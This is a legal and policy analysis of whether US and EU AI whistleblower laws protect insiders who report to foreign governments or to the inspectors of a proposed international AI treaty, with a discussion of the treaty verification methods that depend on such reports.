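# Whether AI whistleblower laws protect reports to foreign governments and international bodies

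## How whistleblower laws decide who may receive a report

A whistleblower law forbids employers from punishing workers for reporting wrongdoing or danger. The worker might be an engineer who has seen test results that her company left out of its safety report. The punishment is often dismissal, but it can also be a demotion, a bad reference or the loss of shares. Most of these laws protect workers only when they report to certain people or bodies, called permitted recipients. A report for which the law forbids retaliation is called a protected disclosure.

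None of the AI-specific whistleblower laws and bills lists a foreign government as a permitted recipient of reports from people inside AI companies, and none lists a treaty body, meaning an international secretariat or inspectorate that checks whether states keep an agreement. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects reports of catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, a federal authority and certain people within the company, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AIWPA), a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would protect reports to supervisors, the Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement and Congress. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, covers reports to national authorities and EU institutions. The omission of foreign governments already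 matters, while the omission of treaty bodies will matter only if states conclude an AI treaty with inspectors, since none is in force.

### Four tests

Whistleblower laws usually protect a person who makes a report only if the law covers that person and the subject of the report, the person holds the belief the law requires, and the report goes to a recipient the law allows.

The European Union's directive protects a wide range of people who report, including employees, freelancers, shareholders, trainees, contractors' staff, former workers and job applicants who learned something during recruitment. The AIWPA would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) identify a gap in this coverage in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis of the bill for two organisations that work on AI risk and whistleblowing. A researcher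 at an outside evaluation organisation may test a developer's model before release and notice that the developer reports only the flattering results. The bill would not protect her because she is neither the developer's employee nor its contractor.

The report must also concern a kind of wrongdoing or danger that the law covers. Traditionally that means a breach of the law, which suits AI badly. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter about their right to warn the public. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. SB 53 also covers some dangers that break no law, but only for staff with responsibility for safety incidents, and only where the danger is death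 or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A treaty would raise the same difficulty. Treaties bind states, so unless domestic law turns their limits into duties for companies, a worker who reports that her employer exceeded a limit may not be reporting a breach of the law.

Under the European directive, she needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true when she reported it and that it fell within the directive's scope. She remains protected if she made an honest mistake, and her motives are irrelevant. LawAI found two standards of belief in SB 53. Good faith is enough to use the anonymous internal channel that large developers must set up, but protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause". An employee with a sincere but thinly supported suspicion can therefore use the channel properly and still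 have no claim under SB 53 if she is identified and her employer retaliates.

### A report to the wrong recipient

Whistleblowers can lose legal protection by reporting to the wrong recipient, whatever the merits of their report. Matthew Neumann and Nicholas Tides audited computer controls at Boeing for compliance with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law on corporate accounting and fraud. From February 2007 they complained to managers that they felt pressure to rate the controls as effective, that outside contractors were helping both to design and to audit the controls, and that unauthorised users could alter the ratings in the software. Later both men spoke to a reporter at the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer*, and Tides forwarded internal emails and documents to her. The newspaper published its story in July. Boeing traced the leak and fired both men that autumn.

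Two Boeing auditors who were fired for giving information to a newspaper sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and lost in *Nicholas Tides, et al v. The Boeing Company* (2011), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California. The provision they relied on covers reports to federal regulatory and law enforcement agencies, Congress, and supervisors or others in the company with authority to deal with misconduct, but not reports to newspapers. The auditors pointed out that the Act also protects a worker who causes information to be provided to a listed recipient, and argued that a press report may eventually do that. The court rejected this reading because it would protect virtually any disclosure to anyone.

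That settled the case, so the court did not need to decide whether the auditors had described the right kind of fraud, and it did not rule on whether their allegations were correct. They would have lost even if they had given a completely accurate account of a serious problem. Their earlier complaints to managers, by contrast, had gone to people on the statute's list. Much the same reasoning would apply to a report sent to a foreign inspectorate instead of a newspaper, at least under statutes structured like this one.

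### Three ways to write the recipient rule

Sarbanes-Oxley, SB 53 and the AIWPA each use a closed list of permitted recipients. The AIWPA is a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed through the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it remains pending, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). A worker can read a closed list and know fairly well which recipients the law covers. However, a body created after legislators wrote the list is not covered until they amend the law, unless a general phrase already includes it.

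Other laws work in tiers, with stricter conditions for wider audiences. A.J. Brown, an Australian scholar of whistleblowing, explained the design to Canadian parliamentarians in testimony available on openparliament.ca. A worker who raises a reasonable suspicion internally is protected automatically, and so is one who reports to a regulator, even if she did not go to her employer first. A worker who goes to a union, a civil society organisation or the media is protected only if the earlier routes have not worked within a reasonable time or if no safe route exists. *Whistleblower Protection Rules in G20 Countries* (2014) listed such three-tiered channels among the areas in which those countries' laws fell well short.

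The European Union's directive adopts a version of this. A worker may choose freely between an internal report, within the organisation, and an external report to a public authority. The directive protects a public disclosure, for instance through the press, if an external report has brought no appropriate action in time. It also protects a public disclosure if the worker reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent, that an external report would expose her to retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach.

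Tiers of this kind depend on how public a disclosure is, and a foreign government does not fit them well. A confidential report to a foreign inspectorate might reach a handful of officials, far fewer people than a newspaper article. But the directive's middle tier includes only Union bodies and the national "competent authorities" that member states designate. A worker who meets the conditions for going public could therefore publish her evidence for every government to read, even though no tier explicitly covers a private letter to one government outside the Union.

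The third model protects the worker no matter who receives the report. The Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers US federal employees, protects "any disclosure" of the listed kinds of wrongdoing, and courts have applied it to employees who went to the press. The Ninth Circuit contrasted this wording with that of Sarbanes-Oxley to show that Congress could write a broad rule when it wanted one. Federal employees have been protected for decades when they disclose directly to the public, so Gitau and colleagues overstate how new this is when they call it unprecedented in the United States.

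The words "any disclosure" do not exclude foreign recipients. But the Act does not protect a disclosure that a law specifically prohibits, or one of information that an executive order requires to be kept secret in the interest of national defence or foreign affairs. Much of what an AI treaty's inspectors would want to know could fall under those exceptions. The Act also does not cover the staff of private AI companies, because they are not federal employees.

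### Why legislators limit the recipients

One reason laws limit who may receive a report is to get it to someone who can act on it. In the Boeing case, the judges concluded from a Senate committee's report on Sarbanes-Oxley that Congress wanted information to go to people with the capacity or authority to act on it. European legislators similarly wanted reports to quickly reach the people closest to the problem and best able to investigate and remedy it.

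This is sensible as long as the listed bodies can act, but LawAI doubts that they can under SB 53. California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene where nobody has broken a law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. A worker could make a fully protected report to an office that can do very little with it. If competence were the only consideration, a treaty body with inspection powers would be a better recipient for reports of a treaty breach than most of the bodies now listed.

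Confidentiality seems to be the best argument against simply adding "any foreign government" to a law's list of permitted recipients. Under the European Union's directive, officials who handle reports have a duty of professional secrecy. They may not reveal who made a report without that person's consent, except where the law requires it in investigations or court proceedings, and they may not use trade secrets beyond what is necessary to follow up. A legislature can impose duties like these on its own agencies but not easily on a foreign ministry, which may also have its own military or commercial uses for the material. Leaving foreign governments off the list hurts workers who have good reason to distrust the authorities at home, because an agency that took part in a breach can also keep the report confidential.

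Another reason to limit who may receive a report is fairness to the accused, since an allegation can damage a company or a manager before anyone has checked it. European law gives the accused the presumption of innocence, the right to be heard and access to the file, and it keeps their identity confidential during the investigation. A newspaper doesn't have to offer these protections. However, a European authority has up to three months to give the worker feedback, or six in justified cases, and an AI company could release a dangerous model well before then.

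The directive softens that cost with its exception for imminent danger. The AIWPA has no such exception, and Gitau and colleagues describe the result as "all-or-nothing": the worker stays within the official channels even when they have plainly failed, or she goes public and loses all protection. They would protect a public disclosure in three situations:

- she has already reported internally or externally, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable period;
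- she reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health;
- she reasonably believes that the official channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

The proposal excludes disclosures of classified information. It would considerably widen the audience for reports, but it addresses public disclosure and would not clearly cover a confidential report to a foreign inspectorate.

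### Retaliation and liability

A worker whose report passes all four tests has protection against her employer. She may still face a prosecutor, or a lawsuit for damages.

Protection from retaliation covers a whistleblower's job and career. Under the AIWPA, for example, a worker who won her case could get reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation. Immunity means she incurs no civil or criminal liability for the disclosure itself. A law can grant one without the other, or grant only partial immunity. The AIWPA would prevent an employer from enforcing a non-disclosure agreement against someone who had made a protected disclosure, but that provision would not protect her from criminal liability.

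The European Union's directive goes considerably further. A worker who reasonably believed that her disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach incurs no liability of any kind for making it, and she can use this as a defence if someone sues her for defamation or for revealing trade secrets. But criminal law still applies if she committed a separate crime, such as hacking, to obtain the information, and the directive does not change the rules on classified information.

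Secrecy, trade-secret and export-control laws can punish a disclosure that employment law protects. Sarbanes-Oxley forbids retaliation only for a "lawful act" by the employee, so a worker who broke a secrecy law in making her report might also lose her claim against the employer. If an amendment only added a treaty body to the list of recipients, a worker who reported to that body could therefore still be prosecuted, and perhaps dismissed.

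### Direct reports and onward transmission

An insider's information can reach a foreign government or a treaty body in two ways. She can contact it herself (a direct report), or she can report to an authority at home, which then passes on the report or its content (onward transmission).

The recipient test applies to whoever receives the whistleblower's report first. The AI-specific lists include the domestic authority but not the foreign body, so a report made directly to the foreign body fails the test. A whistleblower who reports to the domestic authority has already made a protected disclosure by the time the authority decides whether to pass the information on. The Boeing auditors argued that the information they gave a newspaper might reach a regulator, but this did not help them because the newspaper received it first.

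Some laws already provide for passing a report to another authority within the same jurisdiction. California's attorney general runs a whistleblower hotline and refers calls to the appropriate government authority. In the European Union, an authority that lacks competence over a report must forward it securely to the competent authority and tell the worker. Authorities also send information to EU bodies where EU or national law provides for this. These European duties do not include sending information to governments outside the EU or to a treaty body.

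Onward transmission is safer for the worker, but it makes the treaty depend on her government, whose officials decide whether the information leaves the country, how soon, and which parts to remove. This may work well enough when a company has broken the rules without the government's knowledge. But if the government itself is evading the treaty, the worker has given her evidence to the party with the most reason to suppress it.

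## What an AI treaty's inspectors would need from insiders

States have not yet agreed on any AI treaty with inspectors, so proposals are the best guide to what inspectors would need from insiders. One of the most complete comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty article by article, including detailed protection for whistleblowers. The paper acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. Inspectors under a treaty with milder limits would face much the same problem, because they would also have to find out which models, data and code a developer had really used.

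The draft would limit AI training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and developers could do smaller runs freely. For models that already existed when the treaty took effect, the draft would ban further training above 10²³ FLOP.

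Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would also have to be in a facility on the treaty body's register. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would need about a week for a run of 10²² FLOP and two years for one of 10²⁴. Anyone trying to break the ban sooner would have to hide a larger cluster, run undeclared work on chips inspectors already knew about, or lie about a declared run.

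### Hidden sites, undeclared runs and false declarations

Satellites can help find an ordinary data centre because its chips give off a lot of heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes how a state could conceal one by building it underground, releasing the heat into a large body of water, or putting it inside a power plant to disguise its electricity use. If the state makes its own chips, customs records will not show them.

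However, a state would need people to build and run a hidden data centre. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper not yet peer reviewed, point out that few companies have experience of building data centres underwater. A state that hid one there might have to hire such a company, whose employees could report it. Builders, maintenance workers, security guards, suppliers, and finance and legal staff might all know about a hidden site without doing any AI research.

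Inspectors could add up the declared work at a data centre they already monitored and compare it with the chips' capacity. The figures may differ for innocent reasons. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a developer might declare a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips had performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). The difference is five times the largest run that the draft treaty would normally allow. Better measurement may narrow this margin, but an engineer who worked on a secret run would know about it without relying on power measurements.

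A declaration can also be false even if it gives the right number of operations. A developer might show inspectors the safety tests of one model and deploy another, or write code to fool the monitoring equipment. Baker and colleagues expect that some of the researchers and engineers who did the declared work could notice false claims about a model's origin or test results. The managers and officials who ordered the deception would know too.

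Insiders matter even more for the draft's restrictions on research. The draft would restrict work on much more efficient training methods, since these would let a developer reach the same capability with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might be enough for some of this work, and there would be no large site to photograph. Inspectors could check whether approved training runs contained unfamiliar methods, but otherwise they would depend mostly on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services.

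It is hard to know how often insiders would come forward. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini, so a normal project has many potential whistleblowers. But a state planning a violation could pick a small group of loyal people and watch them closely, and AI systems may take over much of the technical work. Baker and colleagues therefore call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear. They still value such programmes as a check on the other methods, because a state tampering with chips or sensors would need more accomplices, any of whom might talk.

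### The draft treaty's whistleblower article

Nuclear inspectors receive information from outside sources, but nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty or its inspection system protects informants from their own governments. Scher and colleagues wrote their whistleblower provisions, in the second paragraph of Article X, to avoid repeating this omission.

The first clause defines a "covered whistleblower" as an employee, contractor, public official, supplier, researcher or anyone else with relevant information. Family members and close associates would also be protected if they helped the whistleblower or if the report put them at risk. This definition is much wider than the AIWPA's and would cover the researcher at an outside evaluation organisation whom that bill leaves out.

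An insider would have to act in good faith and provide "credible information" about an actual, attempted or planned violation, or about another activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction. The draft's examples include concealed chips, undeclared data centres, prohibited research and false declarations. It is sensible to cover planned violations because a report made after a training run has finished may be too late. The draft does not define "credible", so an honest worker with incomplete evidence could learn only after reporting that someone considered her information too weak. The reasonable-grounds test in the European Union's directive would probably serve her better.

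The same clause would protect information given to "the coalition or a Party", meaning the member states as a group or any one of them. On its face, this would protect an American engineer who reported an American violation directly to the Chinese government, or a Chinese engineer who reported a Chinese violation directly to the American government. A narrower treaty could protect reports to the treaty body but not to foreign governments.

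The draft's treaty body, the Coalition Technical Body, would coordinate inspections, set standards for them and receive information. Member states would carry out the inspections using their own capabilities. The technical body would also run a secure and confidential reporting channel that accepted anonymous reports, and each state would set up a domestic channel connected to it. Both the technical body and the states would have to keep the whistleblower's identity secret unless disclosure was strictly necessary.

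The draft would require states to "prohibit and prevent" retaliation by employers and by their own officials. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion and blacklisting, as well as civil and criminal actions, visa cancellation, restriction of movement and imprisonment. The draft would also make non-disclosure agreements unenforceable against a protected report. A whistleblower would therefore get something close to immunity as well as job protection. Most states would need new legislation to provide these protections, just as the United States passed an act in 1998 to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention.

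Mistreating a whistleblower or revealing her identity without authority would breach the treaty. Another state could raise the case, and the accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the dispute continued, it could go to the Executive Council, the treaty's governing body. The Council could require extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. The draft also promises asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

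These remedies have a serious weakness because the Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China and could act only if both agreed. If the United States imprisoned an American for reporting an American violation, it could apparently block any finding against itself. Smaller members would not have this power, so the article would protect their citizens better than citizens of the two countries that develop most frontier AI.

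### From a report to an inspection

Credible information about dangerous AI work could lead to a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. The technical body's information division would analyse the information, and any state could also ask for an inspection. The Executive Council would then request more information, propose an inspection or drop the matter.

If the Council approved the inspection, the state would have 24 hours to give access. In the meantime, other states could watch the site and inspect people and vehicles as they left. Both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection would have to approve the team's members. The draft caps these inspections at 20 a year in any one country.

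Approval would again need consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own territory. An insider's report would still have some use after a veto. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. The other government could also investigate with its own intelligence services. But a whistleblower in either country would take a large personal risk without knowing whether anyone would be allowed to check her account.

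A whistleblower would also have reason to worry about confidentiality. Under the fourth paragraph of Article X, the technical body would have to give the United States and China everything it received, unfiltered. This conflicts with its duty to protect a whistleblower's identity. Even if it removed her name, her government could probably work out who had written a detailed report about a project with a few dozen staff. The treaty could make an exception for whistleblowers' reports, but the technical body would then hold information that one of its two main members could not see. Without an exception, reporting to the technical body would not reliably keep her evidence from the government she was accusing.

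### When a state blocks the message

A government could also block or alter a report before it reached the inspectors. Ordinary internet security protects a message in transit, but Baker and colleagues observe that it does not help someone whose screen is being filmed or whose computer has a hidden back door. They propose that inspectors control a building near the workplace and that the employer periodically send relevant staff there.

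Every employee would make a visit of the same length. If only people with something to report went, or if they stayed longer than their colleagues, the employer could identify them from the visitor log. When all the visits are the same, an engineer who reports a secret training run looks the same from outside as one who reports nothing.

Interviewing every employee becomes difficult at large companies. The chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees. At 15 minutes per person, one round of interviews at either company would take 25,000 hours, about a year's full-time work for a dozen interviewers. That might be affordable for a treaty between major powers, but the employees would also have to travel and leave their work. Baker and colleagues suggest focusing on the staff most likely to know about a violation, although this would reduce coverage.

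It would also let the employer send impostors. To detect them, inspectors could check publication records and social media, test whether visitors had the knowledge their jobs required, and compare a team's size with what is normal for its work. The employer would also have to trust every impostor not to reveal the deception in a private meeting with inspectors.

Some employees may know something important without realising it. An engineer who has been told only about her part of a project might see nothing wrong until she reads what the company declared about the whole project. Baker and colleagues propose letting her read the relevant declarations on a supervised computer. Representatives of both sides would be in the room, but neither could see her screen. This would keep the company's secrets from the inspector and make it harder for the company to intimidate the engineer.

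Inspectors could also interview staff. The draft treaty would let the researcher's home state oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct. This seems a bad idea when that state is under suspicion, because few people would contradict their government with an official listening. Scher and Thiergart instead propose holding interviews in neutral places, with guarantees of privacy and safety.

Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible and estimate that they could be ready in less than a year, but they expect several methods based on secure chips to take one to four years or longer. Their estimate assumes committed support from political leaders, and legislation may well take longer than the practical arrangements. The AIWPA, for instance, has been pending for well over a year.

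Wasil and colleagues list whistleblowers among the methods a state can use without the consent of the country it suspects. This is true when an insider manages to contact a foreign government without help, but regular visits and private interviews need the suspected country's cooperation, including laws that protect the people who take part.

### What domestic law would have to provide

A treaty can oblige states to protect whistleblowers, but an engineer who loses her job will usually need a claim under the law of the country where she works. For inspectors to receive the information described above, that law would have to meet six requirements:

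1. The treaty body is a permitted recipient. The wording must cover whoever carries out the inspections, since a treaty might give this work to an office of the rival government instead of an international organisation.

2. A breach of the treaty is a reportable matter, even if the company has broken no domestic law. The law should refer to the treaty's current limits and avoid copying the numbers. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could change the compute thresholds immediately for 30 days if delay would pose a security risk.

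3. Protection holds when the insider's own government is the violator. She must be able to contact the treaty body without reporting at home first. Her government must also be unable to punish her by other means, such as a secrecy prosecution or a travel ban.

4. Answers to inspectors' interviews are protected. This has to include an answer from someone who does not suspect a violation, because inspectors may recognise its importance only when they compare it with a declaration.

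5. Contractors, data-centre workers and chip-company staff are covered. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, while the most relevant hardware companies employ about a million people. Only a small share of that million would know anything useful, but a law limited to AI developers would exclude them all.

6. The route is fast and confidential. Inspectors need the report while a training run is still under way or the chips are still on site. The insider's identity must stay hidden from both her employer and her government.

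Governments would probably object most to protecting reports of their own violations, because the same rule could help a rival obtain military or commercial secrets. Baker and colleagues would limit this risk by having the two sides agree in advance on what an insider may disclose. The insider could describe a violation and give inspectors enough information to investigate it, but could take out models, data or code only through technology that kept them confidential. A domestic law could protect only disclosures that stay within the same limits.

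### International bodies that exist now

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, which opened for signature in September 2024, has no inspectorate. It provides for a Conference of the Parties, where government representatives discuss how the convention is working and exchange information. States report to the Conference on what they have done, and each state oversees compliance through its own national mechanisms. The convention has no procedure for an AI company's employee to report a violation to the Conference. Its subject also differs from the draft treaty's. It deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, sets no compute limits, and does not require states to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

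The United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents on 25 September 2026, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange is due by November. As reported, these are contacts between the two governments, with no sign of a separate body that could take reports from insiders. An American official might use the incident channel to pass on something an engineer had reported at home, but the official would then be the one informing China. An engineer who contacted the Chinese side herself would be reporting to a foreign government.

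## The European Union: the AI Act and the Whistleblower Directive

A worker in the European Union can already bypass her own government and report to an EU body without losing her legal protection. This is the closest existing law comes to protecting someone who reports to a treaty's inspectors. If she writes directly to the US or Chinese government, or to an international inspectorate, she is outside the Whistleblower Directive's reporting channels. Her best remaining argument would be that her letter was a public disclosure, but that argument is fairly weak.

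### How Article 87 works

The AI Act sets rules for AI systems that companies sell or use in the EU, and for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its whistleblower protection is a single sentence, Article 87, under which the Whistleblower Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of the people who report them. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the article in full in its online guide to the Act, on the page *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*.

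The Act needed this sentence because the directive protects only reports about particular areas of EU law. An annex lists the laws covered, on subjects such as ship recycling and animal welfare, but does not include the AI Act. Article 87 adds infringements of the AI Act and changes nothing else. The directive, adopted in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released, therefore still determines who may receive a report.

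The signatories of the 2024 open letter feared dangers that were not yet illegal. In the EU, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models now have to address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. A worker whose employer ignores one of these risks can therefore report an infringement of the Act. The directive also covers reports of breaches that are very likely to occur and of attempts to conceal breaches.

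The AI Office, the European Commission department that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened a reporting tool for whistleblowers on 24 November 2025. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, reports the Commission's position that until 2 August 2026 the directive would not automatically protect people who reported AI Act infringements. For a little over eight months, people who used the tool therefore had to rely mainly on the Commission's promise of confidentiality.

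Some of them had protection anyway, because their reports also concerned product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), from an organisation that connects AI insiders with lawyers, argued that the AI Act is itself a product safety law, so the directive had covered it all along. The Commission evidently took a narrower view. The disagreement now matters mainly to people who lost their jobs for reporting during those eight months.

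Lawmakers amended the AI Act just before the protection was due to start. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*, an explainer on an independent website, lists no other deferred deadlines in the Act's timetable. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provisions that were not yet in force and that the Omnibus had not postponed still applied from 2 August 2026. Article 87 appears to be one of them, so the protection started on time.

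The Omnibus did affect what a worker can report, because a company cannot infringe a high-risk rule that does not apply yet. However, the duties on general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier AI, kept their dates.

A directive tells member states what laws to pass, so an engineer who loses her job will normally sue under the national law that implements it. EU law generally does not let her enforce the directive itself against a private employer. If her country's law covers a fixed list of subjects that does not include the AI Act, her case may be harder than Article 87 suggests. National judges must interpret their law in line with EU law as far as they can, which would help her, though less than a clear national provision would.

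### The permitted recipients

Companies with 50 or more workers must set up an internal reporting channel for their own workers and may also open it to contractors and suppliers. A contractor without access can report directly to a public authority, as anyone else can.

Internal reports can sometimes leave the European Union. Many AI developers with European offices are American, and the directive's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) describe reporting procedures that serve a whole corporate group. An engineer at a Paris subsidiary might therefore report to compliance staff at the parent company in California. But the directive defines an internal report as a communication "within a legal entity", and a parent company and its subsidiary are separate legal entities, so the engineer would be safer using the subsidiary's channel in Paris.

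Each member state designates competent authorities to receive external reports, which can be regulators, courts, police forces, anti-corruption agencies or ombudsmen. The directive defines a competent authority as "any national authority designated to receive reports", and does not expressly limit a worker to the authorities of the country where she works. A Dutch engineer who distrusted Dutch officials could therefore argue that a report to a designated German authority was protected. But national laws may well be narrower, and a German authority that lacked competence over the matter would have to forward her report to one that had it, possibly the Dutch authority she was trying to avoid. This is the closest the directive comes to protecting a report to a foreign government, and it applies only between member states.

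Article 6(4) of the Whistleblower Directive protects people who report to an EU institution, body, office or agency relevant to the breach, on the same conditions as people who report to a national authority. The directive's recitals mention the anti-fraud office and the agencies for aviation, maritime safety, medicines and securities markets. The AI Office also qualifies because it is part of the Commission. Only a national authority can be a "competent authority" under the directive, so AI whistleblowers who use the AI Office's reporting tool depend on Article 6(4) for protection.

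### The AI Office

The European Commission says the tool is open to people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. They can report anonymously in any EU language and attach documents. A secure inbox lets the office ask them questions without learning who they are. According to Pingen, the office commits to confirming receipt within seven working days and to telling the whistleblower within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the case. Its deadlines for feedback are the same as the directive's.

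AIWI reports that three dedicated staff members receive the reports and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. The AI Office voluntarily adopted the confidentiality standards that the directive imposes on national authorities, a step AIWI calls unprecedented for an EU-level body. AIWI gave the office limited advice on these policies, so it is not wholly independent in judging them, and it acknowledges it cannot verify how they work in practice.

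A worker has to pick the right form, because the AI Office runs a separate complaints tool for the general public. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), that tool requires a name and contact details and does not cover the obligations on general-purpose models. An engineer who used it to send evidence about a frontier model would give up her anonymity and might then learn that her complaint was out of scope.

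The whistleblower tool accepts some reports that the directive does not protect. Its invitation, as quoted by AIWI, covers any activities that "could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", whether or not they infringe the Act. The directive protects only people who report breaches or have reasonable grounds to believe that they are doing so. A worker who knows that an alarming practice is legal can still report it to the AI Office, but she probably has no claim under the directive if her employer identifies her.

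The AI Office has clear authority to act on much of the information it receives, whereas LawAI doubts that California's attorney general has a mandate over catastrophic AI risk. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Omnibus also gave the office exclusive authority over most AI systems built on their provider's own general-purpose model, and over systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The first group would usually include an AI company's own chatbot. The office can demand information about these systems and inspect the company's premises.

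A worker who reports such a system to a national authority may lose time. The authority can ask the AI Office to look into it, but under the new rules in the Future of Life Institute's text, the office then has up to four months to decide whether to use its powers. Reporting directly to the AI Office avoids this step.

This arrangement meets one of the hardest requirements of treaty verification, that an insider should be able to contact inspectors without telling her government first. An engineer in Paris could report a French developer championed by her government, and French officials would have no say in whether the AI Office read her evidence. But they might find out about the case fairly soon, because when the office requests information from a company under its new powers, it must send a copy to the authority in the company's member state. The copy need not mention a whistleblower,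 but if the request is about something only a few people knew, officials or managers may guess there was one.

Member states can accept reports to the AI Office more easily than reports to foreign inspectors, because EU law binds the office and EU courts can review its actions. European legislators would probably not treat a treaty body the same way unless it had comparable safeguards.

The AI Office is a foreign authority for an employee in California. She may use the tool, but AIWI notes that she gets no European protection from retaliation. The directive does cover citizens of non-EU countries, so it can protect an American who works for a developer's Dublin office under an Irish contract. That employee can also report on the American parent company if she learned of the breach through her work, since the AI Act covers companies outside the Union that place general-purpose models on its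 market, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

### A report sent outside the Union

If an engineer in Paris sends her evidence directly to an American regulator, or to the inspectors of a future treaty, she has made neither an internal nor an external report under the Directive. External reports go to competent authorities, which must be national authorities designated by member states. A government therefore could not make an international secretariat a competent authority simply by designating it.

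The result could be different if an EU body carried out inspections under the treaty. If the EU joined a treaty like the draft by Scher and colleagues, under which members conduct the inspections themselves, the AI Office might inspect European sites on the EU's behalf. Article 6(4) would then apply to reports that the office received, if they concerned a breach within the directive's scope. Reports to American or Chinese inspectors under the same treaty would still be unprotected.

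An engineer who reports to the wrong recipient by honest mistake is not protected, because the Whistleblower Directive's reasonable-grounds test applies only to whether her information was true and whether it fell within the directive's scope. She would be protected if she told the AI Office about a secret model that she wrongly but reasonably believed the AI Act covered, but not if she told a foreign inspectorate that she wrongly but reasonably believed was a permitted recipient. The directive requires member states to provide free, independent advice on procedures and remedies, so she could ask before reporting.

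A worker dismissed over a private letter to a treaty body would lose several of the directive's protections. Her dismissal would not count as retaliation, which the directive defines as harm to the worker "prompted by internal or external reporting or by public disclosure". She would also lose the benefit of a rule that ordinarily applies once a worker proves that she reported and then suffered harm. Under that rule, a court must presume that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had justified grounds. The directive's immunity from liability would not apply either, so her employer could sue her for breach of confidentiality or for revealing trade secrets.

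She might try to solve the problem by reporting twice, first to the AI Office and then abroad. The directive would bar her employer from dismissing her for the first report, but the employer could argue that it dismissed her for the second. The presumption of retaliation would still help her because she had made a protected report, so the employer would have to prove its reason. But an unprotected disclosure of trade secrets to a foreign government would be a very strong reason.

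The directive sets minimum standards and lets member states introduce rules that are more favourable to whistleblowers. A single member state could therefore add a treaty body to its own list of permitted recipients. It could also protect reports on subjects that the directive does not cover. However, an Irish amendment would not protect an engineer in Germany, and an AI project can have staff in both countries.

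### Can one foreign body count as the public?

A worker who cannot show that she reported internally or externally may still be protected if she made a public disclosure. Article 15's conditions for public disclosure include having good reason to think that the authorities would not deal with the breach, such as when an authority is "in collusion with the perpetrator of the breach".

That example fits a government that is helping a company evade a treaty, so the conditions for going public are easiest to meet when international inspectors would most need to hear from her. A court might ask why she did not report to the AI Office, which she could have reached without her government's help. She would have a good answer if the office had no power over the project, for instance because it was military, but then the directive might not cover her report.

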